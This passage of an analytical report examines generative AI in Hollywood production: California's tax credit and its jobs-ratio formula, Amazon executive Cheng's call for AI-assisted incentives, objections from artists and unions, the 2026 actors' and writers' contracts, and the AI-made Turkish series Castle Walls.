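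An Otis College study, reported by LAist, found that Los Angeles County's share of national film and television jobs fell from 35 to 27 per cent during 2023, and that no other single city gained the difference. Britain and New York have both doubled their studio space in five years, according to FilmLA, and both offer competitive tax incentives. Cornfield (2026), in *Trump Pushes Federal Film Tax Incentive as Hollywood Crisis Deepens*, counted 39 American states with production incentives and noted that the United States has no national scheme like those of several competitors.

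Beacon Economics' *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry in Los Angeles* lists high living costs and complex filming regulations among the city's problems as a place to film.

These causes need different remedies. Cheaper production could persuade streaming services to order more shows, as Cheng hopes. But Los Angeles would win back market share only if AI made it more attractive compared with London or New York, where producers can buy the same software.

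### How California's credit works

California's film and television tax credit reduces a company's state taxes by a percentage of what it spends on a production in the state. A company whose credit is larger than its tax bill can claim a refund under the programme's rules. The current version began in July 2025 and runs for five years, with $750 million available each year, according to *Program Guidelines 4.0* (2026) from the California Film Commission, the state agency that runs the programme.

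Most series and studio films can receive a tax credit of 35 per cent of their qualified spending. A series that moves to California from elsewhere can receive 40 per cent for its first season. Qualified spending includes crew wages, equipment and stage rental, but not pay for writers, directors, producers or actors other than extras. Only the first $120 million counts, so the basic credit cannot exceed $42 million, or $48 million for a relocating series. Independent films also receive 35 per cent, on up to $20 million of qualified spending, and may sell their credits to other taxpayers.

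A production must either spend at least 75 per cent of its budget in California or do at least 75 per cent of its main filming there. Filming on a volume stage can count if the director and cast take part. There are also minimum sizes:

- A series needs six episodes of at least 20 minutes and a budget of $1 million per episode.
- A limited series can have as few as two episodes, but each must run for more than 40 minutes and cost at least $1 million.
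- A film must be at least 75 minutes long and cost $1 million.

The commission reserves 40 per cent of the money for television made in the state, 15 per cent for relocating series, 35 per cent for studio films and 10 per cent for independent films. Half of the independent money goes to films with qualified spending of $10 million or less. Applicants compete only within their own category, where the commission ranks them by a "jobs ratio":

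jobs ratio = (qualified wages + 35% of other qualified spending) ÷ estimated tax credit

A production can improve its ratio by filming outside the Los Angeles area, or by doing its visual effects or recording its music in California. The commission asks for full documents from the highest-ranked applicants, up to twice as many applicants as it can fund.

Animated films and series can now apply too. They only have to pass the spending test, since they have no filming days. The guidelines define animation as work in which artists create the movement and performances with "a frame-by-frame technique", in 2D, 3D or stop-motion. This definition clearly covers the rough animation that Connie He's team made for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. It may not cover a cartoon made entirely from written prompts, because a video model generates many frames together.

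The guidelines' list of exclusions includes talk shows, documentaries and commercials, but not productions made with AI. Some details could still change. According to the California Film Commission's *Regulations* (2026), the programme is using emergency rules that expire on 7 January 2027, and the commission published revised text for the permanent rules in October.

### A large series and a small AI-assisted one

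The table applies the ranking to the invented series from the earlier person-week example. The conventional series costs $60 million and the AI-assisted series $12 million. Two-thirds of each budget qualifies for the credit, and everyone earns $2,000 a week. The last column shows a version of the AI-assisted series in which the same crew works for 30 weeks instead of 20. All three receive the credit at 35 per cent, with no bonuses.

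| | Conventional series | AI-assisted series | AI-assisted, longer schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $60 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Qualified wages | $30 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Other qualified spending | $10 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Tax credit | $14 million | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| Jobs ratio | 2.39 | 1.93 | 2.39 |
| Person-weeks | 15,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
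| Credit per person-week | $933 | $1,400 | $933 |

For the first AI-assisted series, the commission would add $4 million of wages to 35 per cent of the other spending ($1.4 million) and divide the total by the $2.8 million credit. The result is about 1.93, so the conventional series ranks higher.

However, the small series scores lower because a smaller share of its qualified spending goes to wages, not because its budget is small. At a credit rate of 35 per cent, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1.86 × the share of qualified spending that goes to wages, so the size of the budget does not affect the score. The version with the longer schedule spends the same share on wages as the conventional series and gets the same score. An AI production scores lower when it replaces wages with computing and other purchases.

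A gap in the formula could also help AI productions. When a producer hires an outside visual effects company, the commission treats 70 per cent of the payment as wages, even if the company spends most of the money on computing. If $2 million of the AI-assisted series' other spending went to such a company, the series' ratio would rise from 1.93 to 2.25. This assumes the commission would accept generated images as visual effects, which seems likely for a hybrid production.

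### Cheng's proposal

At AI on the Lot, Cheng urged the audience to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives". He argued that existing incentives tend to favour large productions, while AI would allow more projects with leaner crews. Creative Tech Orbit quoted him as asking "how can we get incentives for smaller crews". He told Masunaga that Amazon had been talking to "a number of bodies" about whether this was possible, and that the question was who was "going to take the ball".

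Cheng didn't name the bodies or propose a rate or a definition of AI-assisted work. Defining it would be difficult because so much ordinary production software now includes AI. Almost any production could claim the incentive if there were no minimum amount of AI, but a minimum might lead a producer to add AI to a show just to reach it.

Cheng is partly right that the credit favours large productions, because its minimum sizes are an obstacle for small ones. *Moses* would have failed on length alone, since it has too few episodes for an ordinary series, its episodes are too short for a limited series, and all three together are too short for a film. But the ranking doesn't favour large productions, the credit has a maximum, and $37.5 million a year is reserved for the smallest independent films.

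AI's savings could also make a show ineligible for the state credit. A cartoon that costs $2 million an episode by conventional methods meets the $1 million minimum. If AI cuts the cost to a fifth, as Cheng says it almost can, each episode costs $400,000 and the series no longer qualifies. The credit would then be unavailable for the kind of show he wants to make in Los Angeles.

Fast production also makes the credit harder to get, because producers have to apply during set periods. A project loses its eligibility if it starts its main filming in California before the commission accepts it, and spending before acceptance earns no credit. A series with a two-year schedule can usually wait for the next application period, but Erwin wrote *Moses* in January and filmed it in March.

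Some of the credit's requirements cost about as much for a small show as for a large one. Every production needs an accountant's report before it receives its credit, and live-action productions also need a safety adviser who works on only one project at a time. Returning series that already receive the credit are guaranteed further funding if they apply on time, which leaves less for newcomers.

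The exclusion of above-the-line pay may matter more than any of this. For a hypothetical $50 million series that spends $20 million above the line, California's credit would be 35 per cent of the other $30 million. That is $10.5 million, or 21 per cent of the whole budget. If AI halved the below-the-line cost, the credit would fall to $5.25 million on a $35 million budget, or 15 per cent. A hypothetical rival state that paid 25 per cent of the whole budget would see its advantage over California grow from $2 million to $3.5 million, even though the series cost less to make.

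Film tax credits in New York and Georgia cover above-the-line pay, according to the payroll company Entertainment Partners. Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass wants California's credit to do the same, and she wants the state to remove the credit's annual limit. These changes would help AI-assisted productions without requiring anyone to define which productions count as AI-assisted.

Entertainment Partners also notes that effects and post-production work does not qualify by itself, so a Los Angeles company that made AI backgrounds for a film shot in London would get nothing from the programme. A separate bill, AB 2319, would create a credit for post-production in California. It was before a state Senate committee in July 2026.

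### AI conditions in a bill on commercials

A California bill on commercials, AB 2403, is a good guide to what legislators and unions might demand in return for an AI incentive. It would have offered up to $15 million a year in credits to companies that make advertisements in the state. Legislators were already working on the bill before Cheng's speech, so it was not a response to him.

The bill would have denied the credit to commercials made entirely with generative AI, according to *Qualified Commercial Production Credit* (2026), an analysis by California's Franchise Tax Board. It would also have excluded commercials that used generative AI "in a manner that replaces the job functions" people typically perform, which would have tended to discourage producers from using AI to reduce their crews.

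The exceptions were broad, though. A producer could use AI for efficiency if it did not replace people in principal creative roles, and could also use it in any way that a valid union agreement allowed. A producer who replaced a painted backdrop with AI could argue that no principal creative role had been lost, but the painter could object that AI had done her job. The bill does not clearly resolve such disputes, so the commission would have had to address them in regulations or leave them to union contracts.

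The Entertainment Union Coalition, which represents several Hollywood unions, supported the bill on condition that it included AI protections for workers, strong labour standards and a requirement that companies do 75 per cent of the production in California. The state's analysis listed no opponents, but a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2403* (2026). A held bill normally does not pass in that session. The committee may well have held it because of its cost rather than its AI rules.

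A bill introduced in New York in 2023 would have barred applicants for the state's film credit from using AI to displace people. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, recommends that the union for film crews negotiate minimum staffing levels, which would limit the savings Cheng describes.

### Would AI bring the work home?

Generated scenery removes one reason for productions to leave Los Angeles, but it also makes some of the county's advantages less important. Beacon Economics counts diverse locations and good weather among the county's strengths, and neither matters much on a soundstage where software generates the landscape and sunlight.

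Subsidies and wages would then matter more. Britain offers a 34 per cent credit on most qualifying film and high-end television costs, and 39 per cent on visual effects. Both credits are taxable, so they are worth about 25.5 and 29 per cent after tax. If generated backgrounds count as visual effects, a producer could have a good financial reason to make them in London. Artists can also generate images far from any stage. The fully AI-made *Castle Walls*, for example, is a Turkish production.

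Subsidies can move a show without help from AI. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved from British Columbia to Los Angeles for its fourth season, and its showrunner, Elwood Reid, said in *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* that California's incentive made the move possible. A season has 22 episodes, so the move brought a lot of steady work.

The wider effect of the larger credit is harder to judge. Productions with the credit accounted for 505 shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier. But total film and television shooting, excluding reality shows, stayed at about 1,300 days, so filming without the credit must have fallen by roughly as much as filming with it rose. The credit may have prevented a further decline, or some of the money may have gone to shows that would have filmed in Los Angeles anyway, and an AI incentive would raise the same doubt.

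Cheng's best answer is that Los Angeles already has the people, the stages and the technology companies. The city has 8.3 million square feet of stage space, more than anywhere else. The work it has lost has gone to many places, so no rival has the same combination yet. Cheng told Masunaga that experienced people in the city can produce great work if they have the tools.

This argument is quite persuasive for hybrid productions made the way Erwin made *Moses*. Effects artists who work after the shoot can be in another country, but if they change the background between takes, it helps to have them on the stage with the director and the actors. Hoodline's *Jon Erwin Says AI Can Save Hollywood Jobs in L.A* (2026) reports that Erwin's company wants to finish shots locally instead of sending the work overseas. Having everyone in one place matters much less for a cartoon or a fully generated drama.

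Smaller budgets could also help Los Angeles, because moving a production adds costs such as flights, hotels and a temporary office. If those cost $3 million for any series, and a rival city is 20 per cent cheaper than Los Angeles, a studio would save $12 million by moving a $60 million series, or $9 million after moving costs. On a $12 million series it would save only $2.4 million, and so lose $600,000 by moving. Los Angeles would lose this advantage if the smaller series also needed fewer flights and hotel rooms, or if the studio could hire nearly everyone in the rival city.

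There is some evidence for this. The county gained market share only in films with budgets under $20 million. Its share of American wide releases of that size rose from 8.3 per cent in 2019–2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2022–2025, Hall reported. Most of these films probably made little use of generative AI, and low-budget films may stay for other reasons, such as the director living nearby. Still, if AI made some expensive films cheap, more of them might stay.

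This argument depends on Los Angeles having the most experienced crews, but the city could lose their skills if they spend years out of work while it waits. The number of film and television businesses in the county fell by 17.2 per cent between 2021 and 2025, a decline that affected prop houses, caterers and post-production companies.

### Smaller crews and a credit for jobs

California legislators expanded the credit mainly to protect jobs. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *2025 Legislative Package* (2025) calls the law the California Film & TV Jobs Act, and the commission says its mission is to keep, attract and increase production jobs. An incentive that paid producers more for hiring fewer people would work against that purpose.

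In the table, $14 million of credits supports either one conventional series with 15,000 person-weeks of work or five AI-assisted series with 10,000 in total, so the state pays 50% more per person-week for the AI-assisted series. It might accept that if the conventional series would otherwise film in London or not be made at all, because 10,000 person-weeks in Los Angeles are better than none. The credit would be a bad deal if the five small series replaced a large one that would have filmed in Los Angeles anyway.

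Small productions are also worth supporting because five series give more writers and directors a chance than one does, and they spread the risk of a cancellation. The state could lower the programme's minimum budgets and lengths and accept applications all year, which would open it to small productions without rewarding small crews. The existing jobs ratio would still favour shows that spent most of their money on people.

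California could instead pay the credit on wages alone. In the example, a rate of about 47 per cent would still give the conventional series $14 million, but the AI-assisted series would get about $1.9 million instead of $2.8 million. The state would pay $933 per person-week for both. Producers could use as much AI as they liked, but the state would not help pay for the computing. Amazon, which sells computing, would probably prefer a credit that covered it.

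## Objections from artists, actors and unions

Cheng's plan needs artists and actors who are willing to work with AI tools. Two days after he presented Amazon's three animated series, the creator of one of them quit. The artist behind the main character in another called for a boycott. In October, the star of an expensive Prime Video drama said he had refused to allow AI on it. Actors and writers have also agreed to contracts that limit, until 2030, how Amazon and other studios can use AI.

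### Jorge Gutierrez and *Punky Duck*

Few artists expected Gutierrez to join an AI programme. Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program* describes him as having a history of speaking up for artists and their control over their work. When the announcement drew criticism, he called *Punky Duck* a big experiment, promised to be as cautious as possible with AI and said his goal was "artists driving tech, and not the other way around". He thought artists would do better to shape how studios use the tools than to reject them.

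According to Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*, his critics objected that developers had trained AI models on copyrighted artwork, that animators could lose their jobs, and that the computing harms the environment. They also said that even the pictures Amazon had picked to promote the series looked poor. Some feared that a respected director would make AI more acceptable and so speed up its spread.

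Critics who fear job losses dispute Cheng's forecast that total employment will rise, and those who complain about the pictures dispute his claim that the results are already good enough. If developers had to pay every artist whose work they trained on, the tools would be more expensive, so some of the savings Cheng promises may come from not paying those artists. The environmental objection would apply even if Cheng were right about jobs, quality and savings.

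On 28 May, the day after the announcement, the director Guillermo del Toro promoted the Mexican stop-motion film *I Am Frankelda* in posts that described it and other animated films as "made by humans for humans". He used the same phrase about his own project *Buried Giant*. Kotaku (2026) connected the posts with *Punky Duck* because del Toro had produced Gutierrez's film *The Book of Life*. However, del Toro did not name Gutierrez, and he had films of his own to promote.

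The same day, Gutierrez wrote that he would leave the comments on his post open so people could express their anger, but would report death threats and anyone who threatened his family. On 29 May he withdrew and apologised to those he had upset. Lang, the publisher of Cartoon Brew, noted that Gutierrez did not say what had prompted his decision. Amazon later replied that it was still excited about the fund's work, but did not explain the withdrawal either.

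Gutierrez did not say that the tools had failed or that Amazon had overruled him, so his departure is little evidence about cost or quality. We also cannot know whether criticism without the threats would have persuaded him. But Cheng says AI works well when skilled people direct it, and fewer of them will volunteer if they think it could damage their reputation.

Gutierrez and his critics also disagree about whether an artist can improve a technology by taking part. A director inside the programme can insist on hiring designers and animators, and *Punky Duck* would have given some of them work. But every respected artist who joins makes it easier for Amazon to recruit the next one and harder for others to hold out for better terms. Unions exist partly to deal with this problem by negotiating the same terms for everyone.

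### Loryn Brantz and BuzzFeed

Brantz created the Good Advice Cupcake, or Cuppy, while she was working at BuzzFeed. In a statement published by Cartoon Brew, she said BuzzFeed had repeatedly promised to do nothing with the character without her input. She said the company gave her no legal rights and told her she would never need them. After news leaked that BuzzFeed was discussing a series, she pleaded with Jonah Peretti, one of the company's founders, not to go ahead. She said he tried to persuade her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but she refused.

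BuzzFeed replied that it owns the character and would have loved Brantz to take part, but that she opposed AI in all its forms. It said people would do the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI as a tool. It added that her opposition could not determine what BuzzFeed did with its own property or stop other artists from working on the series.

Both accounts could be accurate. Companies often ask people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before discussing an unannounced series, so Peretti may have been inviting her to join. The agreement might also have stopped her from criticising the series in public, and The A.V. Club's *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon* treated it as an attempt to silence her.

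Part of this dispute is about ownership and would exist without AI. Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees create as part of their jobs. In her statement, Brantz accuses BuzzFeed of breaking a promise but doesn't claim to own Cuppy. Drawing the series by hand without her would also have broken the promise she describes. To avoid such disputes, artists need a written contract that gives them a share of the rights or a veto.

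Brantz called for a boycott of BuzzFeed and of any animation made with AI, so her objection to AI extends beyond her own character. If she had owned Cuppy, she could have kept it out of the programme, but she would presumably still have objected to the other two series.

The ownership dispute is awkward for Cheng, who had told Variety that Amazon was "human-centric", but it does not contradict any step of his argument. It does raise doubt about what kind of extra shows his savings would pay for, because if a series becomes cheap to make, companies have more reason to reuse characters they already own, with or without the people who created them. Brantz's objection to AI challenges Cheng's claim about quality, because Cheng relies on skilled people to direct the tools and the artist who knows Cuppy best has refused to do so.

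BuzzFeed compared its use of AI to Walt Disney's adoption of Xerox technology, which it said made it easier to do "inbetweening", or drawing the frames between an animator's main poses. But artists still drew those frames by hand. Disney used the Xerox process to copy pencil drawings onto the transparent sheets that the camera filmed, a job inkers had done by tracing. This made animation cheaper when Disney badly needed to save money, but it also eliminated many inkers' jobs. The comparison therefore supports both Cheng's view that cheaper methods can keep a studio producing and the artists' fear of losing their work.

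### Nicolas Cage and the *Spider-Noir* waiver

Nicolas Cage, who starred in the Prime Video superhero series *Spider-Noir*, described Amazon as very AI-friendly and himself as "not an AI-friendly actor" at New York Comic Con on 10 October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *Nicolas Cage Says He 'Probably' Won't Work With Amazon Again*). Slashdot's *Nicolas Cage Didn't Sign Amazon's AI Waiver For 'Spider-Noir'. Series Cancelled* (2026), quoting Variety, adds that he said he had not signed a waiver allowing AI on the series. GeekTyrant's *Nicolas Cage on Why He Joined SPIDER-MAN NOIR* reports that he had already told the New Yorker that AI terrified him.

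The terms of the waiver are not public. Cage did not say when Amazon asked him to sign it, or whether it covered his face, his voice, the use of his performance to train a model, or something else. This is a guess, but the waiver probably concerned Cage's own performance, because a producer does not normally need an actor's permission to generate a street or remove a wire from a shot.

Lee (2026), in *Nicolas Cage Says He Refused an AI Waiver for Spider-Noir*, pointed out that Variety's report did not include Amazon's side, and Amazon does not appear to have answered Cage publicly since. The claim that Amazon asked for a waiver therefore rests on Cage's word.

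Amazon had cancelled the series after eight episodes, five weeks before he spoke (Schneider and Kulkarni, *‘Spider-Noir’ Canceled by Prime Video After One Season*). Slashdot's headline pairs the refusal with the cancellation, but there is no evidence that one caused the other. Gizmodo's *It’s Case Closed for ‘Spider-Noir’ After One Season*, drawing on a Deadline report, attributes the cancellation to a quick fall in audience after a strong start and to the expense of the series, which had a period setting and separate colour and black-and-white versions.

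The decision still surprised people. *Spider-Noir* had 11 Emmy nominations, the most of any Prime Video programme this year, and viewers watched 2.6 billion minutes of it in six weeks. But that total doesn't show how many viewers finished the season, which a studio would want to know before ordering another. Amazon also kept working with Sony, its partner on the series, and Business Today's *Nicolas Cage’s Spider-Noir Comes To An End After One Season* (2026) reported that another of their superhero projects was close to a series order.

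If the reported reasons are right, the cancellation fits Cheng's claim that high costs make shows hard to sustain. AI might have made a second season cheaper, for example by generating 1930s streets, and Amazon could probably have done that without Cage's signature. His refusal mainly casts doubt on Cheng's cost forecast, because a hybrid production needs actors and saves less money if they insist on conventional methods or their lawyers spend months negotiating AI terms, as Gal Gadot's did for *Bitcoin*.

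Few actors can risk refusing a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of their face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American film and television actors, warned its members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer may refuse to hire somebody who does not consent to one. Cage, who told the Comic Con audience that his next job was a season of HBO's *True Detective*, would have much less to lose by refusing than an actor with two lines in one episode.

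### The 2026 actors' contract

SAG-AFTRA's current contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents Amazon and the other big studios, runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Screen Daily reported that 91.4 per cent of the union members who voted approved it.

Producers already needed an actor's consent for many uses of a digital replica, and the contract closes some loopholes. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes:

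- The rules now cover replicas made from ordinary footage of an actor, without a body scan.
- A producer may still alter a performance without fresh consent if the result stays within what the actor performed or the script called for. But the script must be one that the actor received by the last day they performed the scene.
- For productions that start filming from July 2027, a producer needs consent before it uses a replica to dub an actor into another language.
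- During a strike, a producer cannot use a replica to replace work that the actor could refuse to do, if that use requires consent.

The contract has separate rules for "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human actors but do not resemble any identifiable person and do not have a human voice. The best-known AI performer is Tilly Norwood, introduced by Particle6 in 2025. Producers say they do not intend to give a synthetic a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must notify the union and bargain first, and show that the synthetic offers more than a replica of a real actor could. If producers break these rules, the union can seek damages in arbitration that exceed what an actor would have earned.

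Nobody has defined "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Before the talks, the union had suggested a simpler rule, the "Tilly Tax", under which a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay the union as much as it would have paid an actor. The studios refused because they regarded synthetic performers as still hypothetical. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule is itself a deterrent.

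The contract deters producers differently from the tax. Suppose an actor would earn $20,000 for a role. With the tax, a producer who used a synthetic instead would save nothing on pay. Under the contract, a producer who broke the rules and had a 50 per cent chance of paying $60,000 in damages would face an average cost of $30,000, so hiring the actor would be cheaper. If the chance were 20 per cent, the average cost would fall to $12,000, and breaking the rules would be cheaper. The contract's deterrent effect will therefore depend heavily on the first few arbitration decisions.

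The delay could also discourage producers. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is longer than the three weeks Jon Erwin spent preparing *Moses*. A producer who wanted a synthetic performer in a leading role could lose much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

But the definition of a synthetic has gaps. It excludes a generated character with a human voice, so a producer might avoid the rules by hiring a voice actor. It is unclear whether every figure in a generated crowd has a "role". Generated crowds may be a more immediate threat to actors than AI stars. Hannan reports that Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, said in 2025 that AI extras could save millions of dollars. He was promoting *Marty Supreme*, a film in which he acts. Hannan also notes that only performances demonstrably by humans can now win Oscars, but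 that rule does little for extras.

The union will have to live with these gaps for some time. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* points out that the union cannot strike over AI until 2030, and the tools will probably have changed enormously by then.

The contract makes it harder for a studio to save money by replacing its cast, so the lower end of Cheng's cost range is harder to reach. He says Amazon will always use human actors, so the contract would not force him to change his plans much.

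Separate agreements cover animation. One of them, described in SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025), limits the term "voice actors" to humans. It also protects digital copies of a voice that does not sound like the actor's natural one, such as the voice of a duck or a cupcake. It does not protect the artists who draw the characters.

### The writers' contract

Members of the Writers Guild of America approved a four-year contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The contract keeps the AI rules the guild won after its 2023 strike. A studio cannot treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and it must tell writers if it gives them material containing AI-generated text. DLA Piper (2023), a law firm, noted that the guild can also challenge the use of its members' existing work to train AI.

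The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found little new about AI in the 2026 deal. The main addition is a rule that, according to the WGA, requires studios to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and lets the guild ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The actors' contract has a similar rule, but neither rule guarantees payment.

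The actors' rule applies only when a studio sells a licence to an unaffiliated company that is training a publicly available system. Project Nara is Amazon's own system and is closed to the public, so the rule would probably not cover training its in-house models on Amazon's films and series.

Like the actors' contract, the writers' contract fits Cheng's plans but makes it hard to save money above the line. That leaves crews and animators, whose unions have won weaker protections, as the obvious place for studios to cut costs.

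### Crews and animators

IATSE, the union for most American film crews, published its principles on AI in 2023. Hannan describes the union as embracing AI as a tool for members, so long as it does not cost them their jobs. The union's contract treats members' use of AI as union work, so a producer can't take a design task away from the union just because the designer now does it with AI. Under the 2024 agreement, employees also do not have to write prompts if doing so would displace a colleague. Neither rule stops a producer from planning for a smaller crew.

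IATSE's objection challenges Cheng's forecast that there will be more jobs in total. The union's next contract talks are in 2027, and Hannan argues that it should make production with AI as expensive as production without it. If it succeeded, studios would have no savings to spend on extra shows, so both the cost forecast and the argument that AI will create jobs would fail.

A less drastic demand would be a minimum number of person-weeks of work across all of a studio's productions. Amazon could then use small crews on individual shows, as long as it made enough shows to provide that much work. If Cheng's forecast is right, promising this should cost Amazon very little. No union or studio appears to have proposed such a minimum.

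The Animation Guild, a Los Angeles branch of IATSE, represents many of the artists whose work Amazon's cartoons would change. Its 2024 contract requires studios to notify and consult artists about generative AI but does not ban it. Some members of the guild's own negotiating committee opposed the deal, partly because they thought its AI terms were too weak.

The guild and other artists' groups had earlier commissioned the consultancy CVL Economics to survey 300 entertainment executives. In the survey, published in January 2024, three-quarters of the executives said AI had helped their part of the business eliminate, reduce or combine jobs. The groups had an interest in the result, and the survey did not count the people who lost work. It also could not measure jobs on shows that AI might make possible later, which are the jobs Cheng is relying on.

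### Albie Hecht and entry-level work

Albie Hecht, who created *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, sides with Cheng. He claims that AI will create jobs and open technical work to more animators. The second claim is quite plausible, because many people can draw a character well but have never learned to build it in 3D, give it a digital skeleton and light it. If software can turn their drawings into finished shots, they can do work that once required a specialist.

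But when more people can do a job, competition for it tends to lower the pay. Experienced people could still become more valuable, as Cheng expects, if studios start paying more for taste and judgement and less for technical skill, but that would hurt technical specialists.

The tasks easiest to hand to AI include many that studios give to beginners, such as cleaning up drawings, inbetweening and tracing around actors. According to Semafor, Samira Bakhtiar, who manages AWS's media and entertainment business, said that generative AI is collapsing filmmaking into fewer steps. This helps directors who want to see results sooner, but the lost steps might have included an art school graduate's first job.

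Small crews of veterans could become hard to staff if studios hire fewer beginners. Suppose a studio hires 20 beginners a year, and one in four is ready to lead a team ten years later. That gives it five new team leaders a year. If the studio hires only four beginners a year because of AI, it will eventually get only one new leader a year, but it won't notice the drop for the first ten years. The studio could pay beginners to learn even when it doesn't need their work, but a rival could then hire them away. A studio trying to halve its costs is unlikely to take that risk.

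Hecht's prediction and this fear could both be right, since total employment could rise while beginners find less work. Hecht also has a stake in the answer, because Amazon's fund paid for his pilot. The number of people working on his series, and how many are in their first job, would be better evidence than his forecast.

### The Kennedy group's framework

People who argue about AI in film often mean different things by it, from familiar editing tools to machine-made actors. A group convened by the producer Kathleen Kennedy, president of Lucasfilm until January 2026, tried to address this confusion in a document it published in August.

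Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, the dean of the American Film Institute, had been organising private meetings about AI since November 2023. Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, reports that the meetings brought together filmmakers, actors, studio executives and people from technology companies, and that the latest had 120 participants. Most of the participants' names are secret. Rushfield writes as an insider, since he attended the meetings and, according to The Ankler, where he works, sometimes moderated them.

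The group mainly proposes that Hollywood stop treating all AI as the same thing. It uses the term "Human Generative Workflows" for work in which a person keeps detailed creative control over generative technology. Magpie describes the document as a discussion paper and a starting point, so studios don't have to follow it. Kennedy also seems to have reservations about AI, judging by the title of Sanford (2026), *Kathleen Kennedy Just Told an AI Conference That AI Can’t Make Movies*.

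*Dear Upstairs Neighbors* would probably meet the group's description easily, because animators set the movement in each shot before a model painted over it, while a landscape made from a one-line prompt probably would not. Many cases would fall in between, and people could reasonably disagree about how much control is enough. A label like this might have helped Gutierrez explain what he intended for *Punky Duck*, but it would not satisfy artists who, like Brantz, reject generative AI altogether.

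The framework is close to Cheng's own view that skilled people must direct the tools. It is mainly more specific, because a studio would have to show who controlled what. Nara's provenance records could help with that, and California might use the same distinction to define the "AI-assisted" work for which Cheng wants a tax incentive. However, three artists could have detailed control over every shot of a film that would once have needed 300 people, and the framework's definition does not take the lost jobs into account.

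## Castle Walls and how viewers judge AI-made video

An artist can control every shot of a show and still make one that viewers dislike. Cheng says skilled people can already get good enough results from AI, and that the technology is getting past the uncanny valley. *Castle Walls*, a Turkish historical drama that Prime Video released worldwide on 12 August 2026, is a better test of these claims than Amazon's cartoons.

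### How AI Yapım made *Castle Walls*

AI Yapım, which made the series, is the AI subsidiary of Ay Yapım, a Turkish television company that has won three International Emmys. The series has two 15-minute episodes based on the legend of Alamut, a mountain fortress in what is now Iran. Its writers, Kerem Deren and Çisil Hazal Tenim, also worked on the historical drama *El Turco*.

People made all the creative decisions, according to the company's launch statement, which TodoTV News (2026) published. Artists first drew the characters and locations by hand. An in-house AI system then helped with the storyboards, and a video diffusion model called AYDNA generated footage. AI Yapım says it trained AYDNA only on its parent company's licensed catalogue, much as Amazon trained Project Nara's in-house models on its own films and series.

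The team made the first episode shot by shot with inpainting, in which an artist marks part of a picture and a model fills it in to match the rest. This gives the artist a lot of control over each picture, but it is slow. The team used newer generators for the second episode. GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore for its first fully AI-generated television* put the episodes roughly two years apart in AI development and said "it shows". A viewer who stops after the first episode has therefore judged a method that was already out of date.

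Uçar (2026) gave a longer list of tools in *Yapay zekalı ilk Türk dizisi "Castle Walls" yayında*. The team used ChatGPT to develop prompts and ideas, Midjourney to explore possible looks, and Runway and Google's Nano Banana for the characters. They also used Veo, Kling, ComfyUI and Topaz to help generate and finish the video.

That list complicates two of the company's claims. The promise about licensed training data covers AYDNA but not the outside models, whose developers chose their own data. AI Yapım also said that human voice artists dubbed the series in every language, but Uçar lists Runway and ElevenLabs for voices and dubbing. Both could be true if people recorded the lines and software then altered or synchronised them, but neither AI Yapım nor Uçar explains this.

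The company also said that AI did not generate the "acting performances". It probably meant the voices, since it described the series as AI-made from end to end and did not mention filming actors. If so, software produced the characters' facial expressions, which are what is most likely to make viewers uneasy.

*Castle Walls* can show what AI video is capable of, but Cheng's AI Studios and its tools do not seem to have been involved. The launch statement names eight producers but mentions neither AI Studios nor Project Nara. Amazon has also bought the rights to *Çukur: Vartolu*, an AI-made prequel to Ay Yapım's crime series *Çukur*, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ ile yapılan Çukur*. In both cases Amazon seems to be distributing somebody else's work.

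The release of *Castle Walls* shows that Amazon was willing to stream an AI-made series, but there is little public evidence of what viewers thought of it. As of early December 2026, neither Amazon nor AI Yapım appears to have published viewing figures, and there seem to be no substantial reviews of the show's faces, movement or story.

### Was it the first?

The Ankler's headline called *Castle Walls* television's first fully AI-made series, but Barmack wrote more carefully in the article that AI did "much of the visual work".

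AI Yapım called *Castle Walls* the first fully AI-generated "long-form" production to premiere on a major global streaming platform with a worldwide release that included the United States. GamesBeat shortened this to the world's first entirely AI-created television show, leaving out the conditions that made the claim defensible.

Several AI-made series came out earlier:

- *Beyond the Loop*, a four-part anthology, started on YouTube in July 2025. Its episodes run for ten minutes each, according to World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout*, so it is ten minutes longer than *Castle Walls* in total.
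- *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, an Indian series, reached both streaming and broadcast television in October 2025.
- *On This Day…1776*, which the director Darren Aronofsky co-produced, had two episodes on *Time* magazine's YouTube channel by the end of January 2026, nss magazine reported.

How much of each series AI generated is debatable, as it is for *Castle Walls*. But *Mahabharat* is enough to disprove the headline. JioStar, the company behind it, presents it as fully AI-generated. It aired on an ordinary television channel more than nine months before *Castle Walls* and was planned on a far larger scale.

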